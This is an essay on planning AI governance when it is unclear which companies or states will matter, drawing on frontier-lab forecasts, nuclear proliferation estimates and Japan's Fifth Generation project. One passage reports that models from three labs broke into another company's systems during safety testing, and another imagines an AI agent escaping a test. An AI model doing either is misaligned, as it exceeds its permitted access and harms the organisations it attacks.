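# Planning AI governance without knowing who the key actors will be

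## What it means not to know who will matter

AI governance is the effort to steer how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, agreements between governments, controls on hardware and rules that companies set for themselves. Most plans in the field start from a list of actors. Stein-Perlman (2023) describes the usual method as identifying the actors one might be able to affect, working out what they could do and what it would be good for them to do, looking at their incentives, and finding a way to get them to act better. Stein-Perlman's list contains AI labs, states (the United States above all), bodies that set standards, firms that provide computing power, and the communities already worried about AI risk. The method is sensible, but any mistake in the list carries over into the plan.

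The US government's AI safety accord currently covers six companies: SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials met them on 3 December 2026 to set dates for carrying it out, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

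If all six companies keep every promise, the accord gives the government some hold on the firms it considers important in 2026, but none on anyone else. Whether that is enough depends on who builds the most consequential systems in 2029 or 2036. The White House's list has already changed since 2023, when, as O'Brien and Miller reported, seven companies including Amazon and Microsoft gave the Biden administration voluntary safety commitments. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is among the six in 2026, while Nvidia and SpaceX are new.

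### Four ways to matter

Amazon still matters. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has computing deals with Amazon's cloud business, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A firm can drop off a list of leading developers and still have considerable power over those that remain, so we should be careful about what we mean by "matter".

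A key actor is an organisation or state whose choices largely decide how advanced AI turns out. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from about 2023, has a similar definition and adds a useful split. Some key actors shape the outcome directly (the review calls them first-order), and others do so "by strongly affecting such decisions made by other actors" (second-order). Within that split there are four roles:

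- The leader trains the most capable systems and decides first how to use or release them.
- A supplier sells something the leader cannot easily do without, such as chips, the machines that make chips, or cloud computing.
- A gatekeeper can permit or refuse. Under a presidential order of June 2026, Nolan reports, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered" frontier models for government review.
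- A source of harm does the damage, on purpose or by accident, whatever its rank among developers.

Leaders and sources of harm are first-order actors, while suppliers and gatekeepers are mostly second-order. One organisation can hold several roles. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and also provides it with computing power. Its parent company, Alphabet, has invested in Discovery Loop, a startup that Google's departing chief scientist, Jeff Dean, founded with three colleagues. Alphabet will also supply the startup's computing resources for at least the first year.

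Even the leading company is hard to identify. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast of who would lead at the end of that year, ranked five companies on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the automation of their own research. Google had the best average rank, but the forecaster picked Anthropic, which came last on data and computing power, because talent and automated research seemed to deserve more weight. The same rankings can support either choice, so a planner has to decide what counts as being ahead before naming a leader.

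### Who and when are different questions

Actor uncertainty means not knowing which organisations or states will be key actors. Discussions of AI strategy give far more attention to timeline uncertainty, which means not knowing when AI will reach a given level of capability. Settling one would not necessarily settle the other, though it is easy to assume it would.

Knowing when powerful AI will arrive would not be enough to identify the key actors. Suppose a minister learns for certain that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive in March 2031. The minister now knows how long there is to prepare, which is very useful, but still does not know whose laboratories to inspect or which government to negotiate with. Likewise, someone who learned that Google would get there first would still not know whether to plan for two years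 or fifteen.

*Advanced AI Governance* separates the question of when advanced AI will arrive from the question of who will develop and deploy it, listing the first under "technical parameters" and the second under "deployment parameters". Forecasters separate them too. The Information reported that traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI as smart as a person) was equally likely to arise before or after 2036. Separate Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop it first.

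Forecasters give even the favourite only about a one-in-three chance of developing AGI first. In *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Alphabet stood at 34.6%, OpenAI at 21.2% and Anthropic at 18.2% when the question opened in August 2025. In 2026, Alphabet was at 33.1%, Anthropic at 26.4% and OpenAI at 21.6%. The crowds are small (78 forecasters in 2026) and the figures are imprecise, but they give a rough idea of how much coverage a list of companies provides. Coverage is the chance that a measure reaches the actor that turns out to matter. If that actor is the first developer of AGI, a measure that reaches only Alphabet has coverage of about 33% on the 2026 figures, and one that reaches all three companies has about 81%.

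### How a list goes out of date

The two uncertainties are distinct but linked by turnover, the rate at which the set of leading actors changes. The longer powerful AI takes to arrive, the more time somebody new has to take the lead.

A simple model makes the connection visible. Let *p* be the chance in any one year that today's list stops containing the leader. The chance that the list still holds after *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^*t*. With *p* at 15%, it holds with probability 0.85² = 72% after two years and 0.85¹⁰ = 20% after ten. The 15% is purely illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it:

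| Yearly chance that the list fails | Still holds after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 15% | 72% | 44% | 20% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% |

If a planner takes the 15% rate and thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in ten, the chance that the list holds when it is needed is the average of 72% for two years and 20% for ten, or 46%. Nearly four fifths of that comes from the two-year case, so a plan that relies on today's names depends largely on AI arriving early, whether or not the planner intended that.

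The model leaves out that firms can regain a lead they have lost and that governments can revise their lists, both of which help the planner. Under the 15% assumption, a government that accurately redraws its list every two years keeps the list's accuracy from falling below 72%. But this only helps if the government can change the measure as quickly as the list. Adding a seventh signature to a voluntary accord might take weeks, while adapting an institution that took five years to build around one company would probably take much longer.

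The evidence on how quickly the key actors change differs depending on whether one tracks the leader or the list of contenders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than fifty benchmarks into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then led it through June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Impressions of who was winning changed almost as quickly. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes OpenAI as looking unstoppable through the fall of 2025, then Google as the lab to beat, then Anthropic as in control of the story by spring.

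Yet in Epoch AI's data, every record-setting model from March 2023 to June 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which repeatedly overtook one another. *Advanced AI Governance* also lists these three first among the firms pursuing AGI. Anyone who planned around them in 2023 would have covered the leader, by this measure, for more than three years.

That is real evidence for a stable list, but it is weaker than it seems, because we can't distinguish a slow rate of failure from a moderately fast one using a single short run. If the true yearly chance of failure were 15%, three and a quarter years would still pass without a failure about six times in ten. At 30%, that would happen about three times in ten.

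Forecasts about newcomers also favour the incumbents. In October 2026 FutureSearch estimated when several young labs might have a model at the frontier. Its median for Reflection AI was October 2031. For Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion before releasing any model or paper, the median was 2036, and Discovery Loop might never get there. The main obstacles FutureSearch gave included the incumbents' resources and the likelihood that a larger company buys the newcomer first. Forecasts like these cover only labs that already exist, so they cannot identify the "future frontier labs, currently not known" listed in *Advanced AI Governance*.

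### What keeps the list short, and what lengthens it

A good part of the incumbents' advantage comes from spending on computation. To train a model, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. Runs of that size need many thousands of specialised chips, and their high cost is one reason there are so few frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest current capability.

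However, a developer can come close to a recent frontier without matching the budgets of the firms that set it. Kimi K2.5 appeared in January 2026, about half a year after Grok 4, and scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index with roughly an eightieth of the training compute. Epoch AI marks the compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative, so the ratio could be well off, but the point would hold even if the difference were much smaller.

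One way to do that is distillation, in which the follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's spending without repeating it. Another way is to start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People who download it can also train it further, and the original developer has no practical way to take it back.

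Moonshot shows how a list of key actors can miss a developer that later matters. *Advanced AI Governance* names seven Chinese labs and institutions, followed by an "etc.", but not Moonshot. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than any model released before March of that year. The omission is a failure if the list was meant to include every developer within a few months of the leader, but not if it was meant to include just the leader, since Moonshot has not led.

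### Whether the leader is the one to worry about

That second failure matters more for some risks than for others. Some outcomes depend only on the leader. If the worry is that the first company to build an overwhelmingly powerful system will use it badly, a measure only has to reach that company, so 90% coverage of the leader amounts to 90% coverage of the problem.

Other risks are weakest-link risks, which any one careless or hostile actor can cause, regardless of who leads. Suppose five actors could each cause the harm, and a measure has a 90% chance of reaching each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it reaches all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With twenty actors, it is 12%. To have a 90% chance of reaching all of a group of five, the measure would need a nearly 98% chance of reaching each one.

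Independence is a strong assumption. If the measure fails only for a reason common to all five actors, such as a court striking it down, it misses all of them or none, and joint coverage stays at 90%. If it never misses more than one actor at a time, joint coverage falls to 50%. An uncovered actor also may not do any harm. The arithmetic concerns only the chance of leaving somebody out, which grows quickly with the number of actors who could cause harm.

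Events in the summer of 2026 fit the weakest-link pattern. Nolan reports that Meta became the third major lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, scored about seven points below an OpenAI model released the same day, a gap of roughly half a year at the recent pace of progress. A model that far behind can still cause this kind of harm if it is capable enough to break in.

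Open weights raise the number of possible sources far beyond five. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a finding from October 2026 that the best open-weight model trails the closed frontier in cyber capability by six to seven months. If that gap persists, a cyberattack capability that first appears inside one company will be available about half a year later to anyone with the hardware to run the open-weight model. Knowing who leads is then of limited use for prevention, but watching the leader still gives defenders several months' notice of new capabilities.

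### Measures that name someone and measures that do not

An actor-specific measure, such as the six-company accord, works only through actors that are named or already identified. Under the accord, an external auditor inside a company can learn things that no general rule would reveal, but the auditor has no access to companies outside it.

An actor-neutral measure applies to anyone who meets a condition, or protects against a harm no matter who causes it. For example, a programme that finds and repairs security flaws in hospital software protects patients whether the attacker is a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or an AI agent that has escaped from a test. Its designers do not need to guess which of them will attack. But the protection may be weak, and even hospitals that nobody ever attacks bear the cost.

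Most real measures lie somewhere in between, and their wording is a poor guide to where. The review framework that the White House agreed with AI companies in August 2026 is formally neutral. According to Nolan, who relies on reports and unnamed sources because the text is secret, it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, whoever makes them. But only a handful of companies attended the briefing, neither condition is clearly defined, and the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. In practice, it may apply to few companies beyond those that helped settle its terms.

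A measure can also avoid assumptions about one kind of actor while relying on assumptions about another. Controls on the sale of advanced chips bind every developer that needs those chips, so they don't require guessing which developer will lead, but they do assume that today's suppliers will remain the important ones. Even a law with a compute threshold, which covers any developer that uses more than a set amount of training compute, assumes that the dangerous developers will use a lot of it.

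Stein-Perlman mentions that planners could start from the decisions they want to affect instead of from actors. This makes a plan depend less on who the actors are. For example, a plan can start from the expectation that somebody will decide whether to publish the weights of a model that can break into power grids, even if who that is changes. At some stage, though, a person has to sign something or submit to an inspection, and the plan then has to identify specific actors. The choice between deep measures with uncertain coverage and shallow ones with wide coverage then depends largely on regret, meaning how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

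Past cases can help show how much depth is worth giving up for coverage, since governments, companies and campaigners have planned around lists of key actors many times. Each case raises the same four questions: whom the planners expected to matter, what they built on that expectation, who mattered in the end and in which of the four roles, and how much of what they built still worked. The last question is worth asking whether the forecast was right or wrong. If it was wrong, an institution designed for one set of actors may still bind another, and if it was right, a measure can reach the intended actor without changing what that actor does.

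## Forecasts of which states would get nuclear weapons

The United States set out to build an atomic bomb because it expected Germany to get one first. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and leading physicists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be as much as two years ahead (Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, recalled that without positive knowledge to the contrary, the Americans had to assume Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with all of German industry behind them (quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

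This was wrong for most of the project. By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed and kept only a research programme going, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, and that the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. Proof came in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. The Alsos Mission, a unit sent to find out how far Germany had got, captured documents in Strasbourg. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, wrote that the documents showed Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research.

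Almost nothing changed. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, describes asking to leave once it was evident that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He was the only scientist to leave for moral reasons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. Some of those who stayed wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, by Rotblat's account, were content to let other people decide how their work would be used.

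Groves's reasoning is hard to fault while the evidence was missing, because racing against nobody would waste money, whereas ignoring a real German bomb could have lost the war. But the project seems to have had no plan in case Germany dropped out, and the bomb could be used against any country. The target shifted gradually from Germany to Japan. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

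American intelligence then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. The historian Houghton writes that the consensus put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953. The test came almost four years sooner, in August 1949. Five days before the test, an official report had repeated mid-1953 as the most likely date.

### Scoring the lists

At first American analysts asked which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. When France tested a bomb in early 1960, they began to talk about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of other states would follow (National Security Archive, 2025). This is probably the clearest earlier case of governments planning for key actors they could not yet identify.

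In an October 1960 debate excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), John F. Kennedy spoke of indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964; the actual number was five. As president in March 1963, he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and then spoke of a possible 15, 20 or 25 during the 1970s (quoted in Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). At the end of 1975 there were at most seven, counting India, which called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, and Israel, which has never declared its weapons. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, counted nine nuclear powers.

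We need lists of names, not just totals, to check whether the forecasters had the right countries in mind. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) collects many such lists from declassified intelligence estimates and published studies. The National Planning Association, an American research organisation, concluded in 1960 that twelve countries could each make a few plutonium bombs within five years. In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade. In 1975 the CIA listed ten more states with the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives.

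| Forecast | States named | Those that built weapons | Later builders not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 (first tier) | Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, France, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany | China, France, India | Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa |
| McNamara, 1963 | Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa, Sweden | China, India, Israel, South Africa | North Korea, Pakistan |
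| CIA, 1975 | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Taiwan | Pakistan, South Africa | North Korea |

Three of the twelve states on the first list built nuclear weapons, as did four of the eight on the second and two of the ten on the third. The first count is generous because it includes France, which had already tested its bomb early in 1960. Including the Association's lower tiers would add South Africa, but not Israel or Pakistan. Together the three lists name 24 different states, six of which built weapons.

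Yusuf defends the forecasters by arguing that every country that eventually got the bomb had been on a list of suspects, so their errors were about how many states would build weapons and when. Their timing was certainly poor. In 1957 American intelligence thought China was more than a decade away from starting a weapons programme that could move quickly. In 1960 it forecast a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964, and in 1962 it suggested that the test would be delayed past 1963, perhaps by several years. China tested in October 1964, using enriched uranium, although every estimate had predicted plutonium. India's test came six or seven years later than the 1963 estimate had projected.

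The claim about names also holds, but only because it pools dozens of lists made over sixty years, and someone planning in 1963 could not have used the 1975 list. McNamara's eight names from 1963 include four of the six states that later built their first weapon. The CIA's ten names from 1975 include two of the three states that followed, if India and Israel are counted as already armed. In both cases, a measure aimed at the listed states would have covered about 67% of the states that went on to build weapons. North Korea is on none of the three lists, and among the lists that Yusuf reproduces it appears only after the Cold War.

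To include more of the states that later built weapons, forecasts would have had to name many more countries, and even a longer list could still miss some. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton named two dozen more states that might get nuclear weapons by 1995. Two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, built weapons, but the list again left out North Korea. Whether a long list is useful depends on its purpose. A large intelligence service can watch 24 countries, but offering all of them a military alliance would be impractical.

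Some of the states named in forecasts may also have stayed non-nuclear because the forecasts led governments to reassure or pressure them. Yusuf thinks intelligence warnings may have contributed to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson's emphasis on arms control. But prevention can't explain most of the errors, because most of the named states never began a weapons programme. Pelopidas (2011) notes in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that even the most pessimistic studies find only 39 states that ever engaged in any military nuclear activity. Ten of them got weapons, and 28 gave up their ambitions.

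### Ability is easier to see than intent

Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters looked at whether a country could build a bomb and paid too little attention to whether it wanted one. The National Planning Association ranked countries by technological and industrial capability. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. That was nearly true of the few states that had bombs then, and it made industrial economies look like future nuclear powers. Sweden, Japan and West Germany, which Yusuf calls the three most obvious errors, were all rich and technically capable.

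The explanation is surely right about those three, but the forecasters who did consider intent were not much more accurate. McNamara's memorandum rated China's motives as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and those of the other five states on its list as low or unclear. Two of the three states with stronger motives built weapons, but so did two of the other five, India and South Africa. The CIA's 1975 list took incentives into account and had the lowest score of the three lists. These numbers suggest that judging intent is difficult, though they are too small to prove that it is useless.

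In 1962, for example, Beaton and John Maddox predicted that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada, which were capable of building nuclear weapons but had chosen not to, would keep to that choice. They were right about Sweden and Canada, but Brewer and colleagues note that India's programme turned toward weapons after the Chinese test of 1964. A country's reactors and engineers are visible and change slowly, but its intentions can change after a single test by a neighbour or a change of government, so a planner who relies on intentions has to keep reassessing them.

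Forecasters revised their lists, but mainly in response to the last surprise. The American estimate of 1966, made after China's test, dropped every developed country from the first tier of candidates. It correctly named India as the only state able to build a bomb within several years, and it placed Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt further off. A year after India's test in 1974, the CIA had its list of ten countries. This is a discouraging precedent for a government that plans to keep its list of key actors current by revising it, because the revisions tended to come just after they would have been most useful.

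### An experiment with three physicists

In the spring of 1964, before China's test, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how hard it would be for an unknown country to design a bomb. It started with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature and some unclassified technical help, including computer time, but had no access to secret information about weapons.

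The designers' task was to produce a credible design for a weapon with a militarily significant yield that would affect a small nation's foreign relations if built in small numbers. The laboratory took care not to give them hints. A committee monitored their work but communicated with them only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal that they were on the wrong track.

The physicists chose to design an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. They believed that a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would have been much quicker to design, but they expected implosion to be more efficient and to leave more room for later development. They also admitted that they found it the more appealing problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick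 results than about the problem's appeal. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, the design was ready for a hypothetical test. Dobson later recalled a senior colleague, James Frank, saying that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

That remark is most of the public evidence that the design would have worked, because government censors removed the technical evaluation from the released reports. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that the surviving fragments are unfavourable. The laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the designers' figures, and the reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects a yield of a few kilotons at most, well below Hiroshima's. The three designers were also not typical physicists, since Frank placed them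 in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The Experiment's estimate of what a bomb would cost does not depend on whether the design was good, because plutonium was by far the largest expense. Making 50 kilograms of it would take a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium, at a typical cost of $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Even a state with a perfect blueprint would need all of this, and a reactor is much harder to hide than a few physicists designing a bomb.

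This is the argument for controlling fissile material, meaning the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and for relying less on secrecy. Groves had already conceded part of it in 1945. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) reports his testimony that the big secret was that the bomb had gone off at all. The Experiment gave officials at the CIA, the State Department and other agencies, who heard briefings on it until 1968, a concrete reason to doubt that secrecy would hold back a determined state. But it can't be credited with turning policy toward controlling material, because most of its findings were classified and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, had existed since 1957.

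### Rules that did not need a list

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state that joins promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The drafters did not have to decide whether Sweden was more likely than Pakistan to seek them, because both could make the same promise.

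The date made the rule simple, but it also permanently divided states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. India has given that discrimination as its official reason for having nuclear weapons.

The Agency's inspectors check the promise by applying safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors measure and count it to see whether any is missing. The Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as its measure of the material needed for one bomb. Inspectors can notice that 8 kilograms are missing without working out what the government intends. Pelopidas observes that technical barriers to building a bomb remove "the need to identify the proliferators and to uncover their motives".

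The Non-Proliferation Treaty is actor-neutral, but it binds only the states that consent to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. South Africa joined in 1991, after it had built six bombs and dismantled them. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. A rule that nearly every country accepts can therefore still cover few of the countries that matter, because a government that wants a bomb has the most reason to stay out. Brewer and colleagues nevertheless count treaties among the barriers that have kept the number of nuclear states at nine, and the consequences of breaking the treaty may well have restrained undecided governments.

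India's test in 1974 exposed another gap. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and India had not joined the treaty, so the test did not break it. In response, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for selling nuclear equipment and material. These conditions could reach states outside the treaty because they did not require the buyer's consent. However, they relied on knowing who the sellers were, as controls on advanced chips also do.

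Governments could also make exceptions to the rules for a particular country. In the 2000s the United States agreed to civilian nuclear cooperation with India, the first such deal for a state outside the treaty. Some analysts welcomed it for bringing India under tighter controls, while others feared it would encourage exporters to sell to other countries of concern.

Security guarantees, by contrast, were actor-specific, because the United States had to choose which countries it would promise to defend, such as Japan or West Germany. They also addressed intent directly, by giving a government less reason to want its own bomb. The American estimate of 1960 predicted that European countries able to build weapons would hold back as long as the guarantees were credible, and most did.

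The record of security guarantees is mixed, though. Pelopidas points out that Britain and France built weapons despite American protection, and that, without any such protection, South Africa gave up its weapons and Libya stopped trying to build them. Egypt, which had no firm guarantee from Moscow, abandoned its nuclear ambitions around 1970 even though its military position had worsened and Israel's programme had become better known. A guarantee's effect also depends on whether allies trust the country that gives it. Brewer and colleagues warned in 2020 that allies were losing confidence in American commitments and were therefore more likely to seek weapons.

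### Suppliers nobody had listed

The suppliers' rules were designed for governments that export openly. In 2003 it emerged that a network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had been secretly selling nuclear hardware and technology. Its best-known customers were Libya, Iran and North Korea. Iran bought centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. This let it obtain some of the equipment for the costly material stage without going through any government that had agreed to the rules.

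Intelligence services had been watching Pakistan since the 1960s as a possible builder of nuclear weapons. It then became the base of a supplier, a possibility the early lists did not include. As Yusuf acknowledges, analysts in the 1990s did foresee nuclear black markets, but they mostly expected the supply to come from Russia, where the Soviet collapse had left poorly guarded material and unemployed scientists.

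Stopping the network therefore depended on finding particular people and firms. But the neutral controls on material were useful too, because a customer that bought centrifuges still had to obtain uranium, enrich enough of it and hide the effort from inspectors. Libya had not managed all of this when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

How much of this applies to AI depends on whether AI requires something as scarce and countable as plutonium. Even plutonium and uranium can't be counted exactly. The world total that Yusuf cites for highly enriched uranium in 2007 could be off by 300 tonnes in either direction, because nobody outside Russia knew the exact size of the Russian stockpile. At 25 kilograms per bomb, 300 tonnes is enough for 12,000 bombs. But stealing uranium at least leaves a shortfall that an inspector could find, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original file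 in place, and the copy can easily be copied again. Chips are closer to plutonium, since they are physical objects that few factories can make.

Demand for AI also differs from demand for nuclear weapons. Most states that could have built a bomb never tried, which is a large part of why the forecasts were too high. Companies and governments have commercial reasons to want more capable AI whether or not they feel threatened, so a forecast that counts everyone able to build it may overshoot by much less.

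## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American response

The nuclear forecasters mostly named too many countries, but in the early 1980s many Western observers of computing thought a single country, Japan, was most likely to dominate artificial intelligence. Wellisz (2024) writes in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers were deeply afraid Japan would become the leading economic power through industries such as consumer electronics and semiconductors.

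The fear had some basis. From 1976 to 1980, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five rival computer makers into a joint project on very dense chips. The project cost 72 billion yen, of which the government paid 30 billion, and by 1980 Japanese firms led the world in the technology. This account comes from Ray (1993), *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, which compares Japanese and Western programmes and was written by an evaluator of the British one.

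In October 1981 Japan announced a more ambitious project, the Fifth Generation computer. Engineers defined the first four generations of computers by their components, from valves to dense chips. The fifth would differ in its ability to understand speech, reason, and explain how it reached its conclusions.

### A bet on logic

The project had its own laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which opened in April 1982. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 researchers under 35, most of them from eight electronics companies. They had ten years to build a prototype with 1,000 processors working in parallel on different parts of a problem.

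ICOT's statement *Aim of the Project* treats logical inference from stored knowledge as the core function of future computers. The researchers therefore chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and a rule that the mother of a parent is a grandmother, the machine can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. A useful program might need thousands of rules, and the researchers planned to spread the work of applying them over many processors.

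MITI also favored logic programming for a competitive reason. Europeans had invented it, and the ministry hoped that a technique developed mainly outside the United States would let Japan leapfrog the American industry, according to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009). Success would also answer the complaint that Japan only copied.

### The forecast and a dissent

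*The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), an extract from their book of the previous year, made the best-known case that the plan would work. Edward Feigenbaum led one of the main American groups developing expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Pamela McCorduck was a science writer. They thought even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business. Whoever led in this technology would have a clear advantage in economics and war, they argued, and Japan might have that advantage by the mid-1990s.

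They argued that reasoning machines would determine which countries were powerful, that such machines would come from putting human knowledge into computers, and that Japan had a national plan for doing this while the United States had none. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* brought the prediction to general readers in August 1983.

John McCarthy, another leading AI researcher, doubted the second step. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he expected ICOT to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programs, which he considered straightforward engineering. But he thought giving a computer common sense required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he learned that no one was.

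McCarthy also noticed that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur on their own governments. Feigenbaum was an expert on the subject, but an American programme to match Japan's would probably have paid for research like his. A government has reason to get a second opinion when the people describing a rival would also receive the money to compete with it, though Feigenbaum's stake in the funding doesn't show that he was wrong or insincere.

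The book contained some evidence against its own forecast. A minority of ICOT's researchers came from firms that expected the project to become an international embarrassment and had sent staff only under pressure from MITI.

### What other countries built

Ray cites a count of some 20 national programmes that followed the Japanese announcement. These were the main responses in the United States and Europe:

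| Response | Start | Money | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | 1983 | About $1 billion from the Department of Defense | Practical demonstrations of advanced AI and parallel computing within ten years |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), United States | 1982 | Paid by member companies | Long-term research on semiconductors and computers |
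| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1983 | £350 million, including £200 million from government | A more competitive British information technology industry |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | $5.6 billion | Joint research on microelectronics, software, automated manufacturing, and business and home systems |

MCC was the most unusual of these for its country because fierce competitors paid for a shared laboratory in Austin, Texas. American antitrust law, which prohibits collusion between companies, had discouraged such collaboration. Ray reports that MCC was possible only because the law changed, and that Congress passed several bills during the 1980s to clarify how antitrust rules applied to joint research.

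Britain had first hoped to work with Japan. Its officials found that the Japanese felt self-sufficient in hardware and mainly wanted access to British academics, especially in AI. One of those academics, Donald Michie, reportedly said working with Japan would be like "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner". Britain then funded about 200 joint projects between its own companies and universities.

### Why Japan did not lead

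ICOT met its targets for the first phase, which ended in 1984, but found the later targets harder to meet. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* gives 512 processors for the largest prototype, about half the number planned. Ray gives 256, relying on a press report from ICOT's 1992 conference.

The project also received less money than predicted. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had reported that the state would spend about $450 million and that industry would match or even double that, for a total of at least $900 million. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) puts the actual investment at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million. According to Ray, the government provided all of it, and the companies contributed only researchers, whose costs the government covered.

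The participating companies had little reason to put money into the project. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) reports that they refused to turn the hardware developed by ICOT, the project's research institute, into products. NEC was officially an enthusiastic member, but it kept its logo off the equipment it exhibited in 1992. Ordinary processors were improving so fast that general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems in California overtook ICOT's specialised machines. ICOT eventually planned an extra year to rewrite its programs for conventional computers.

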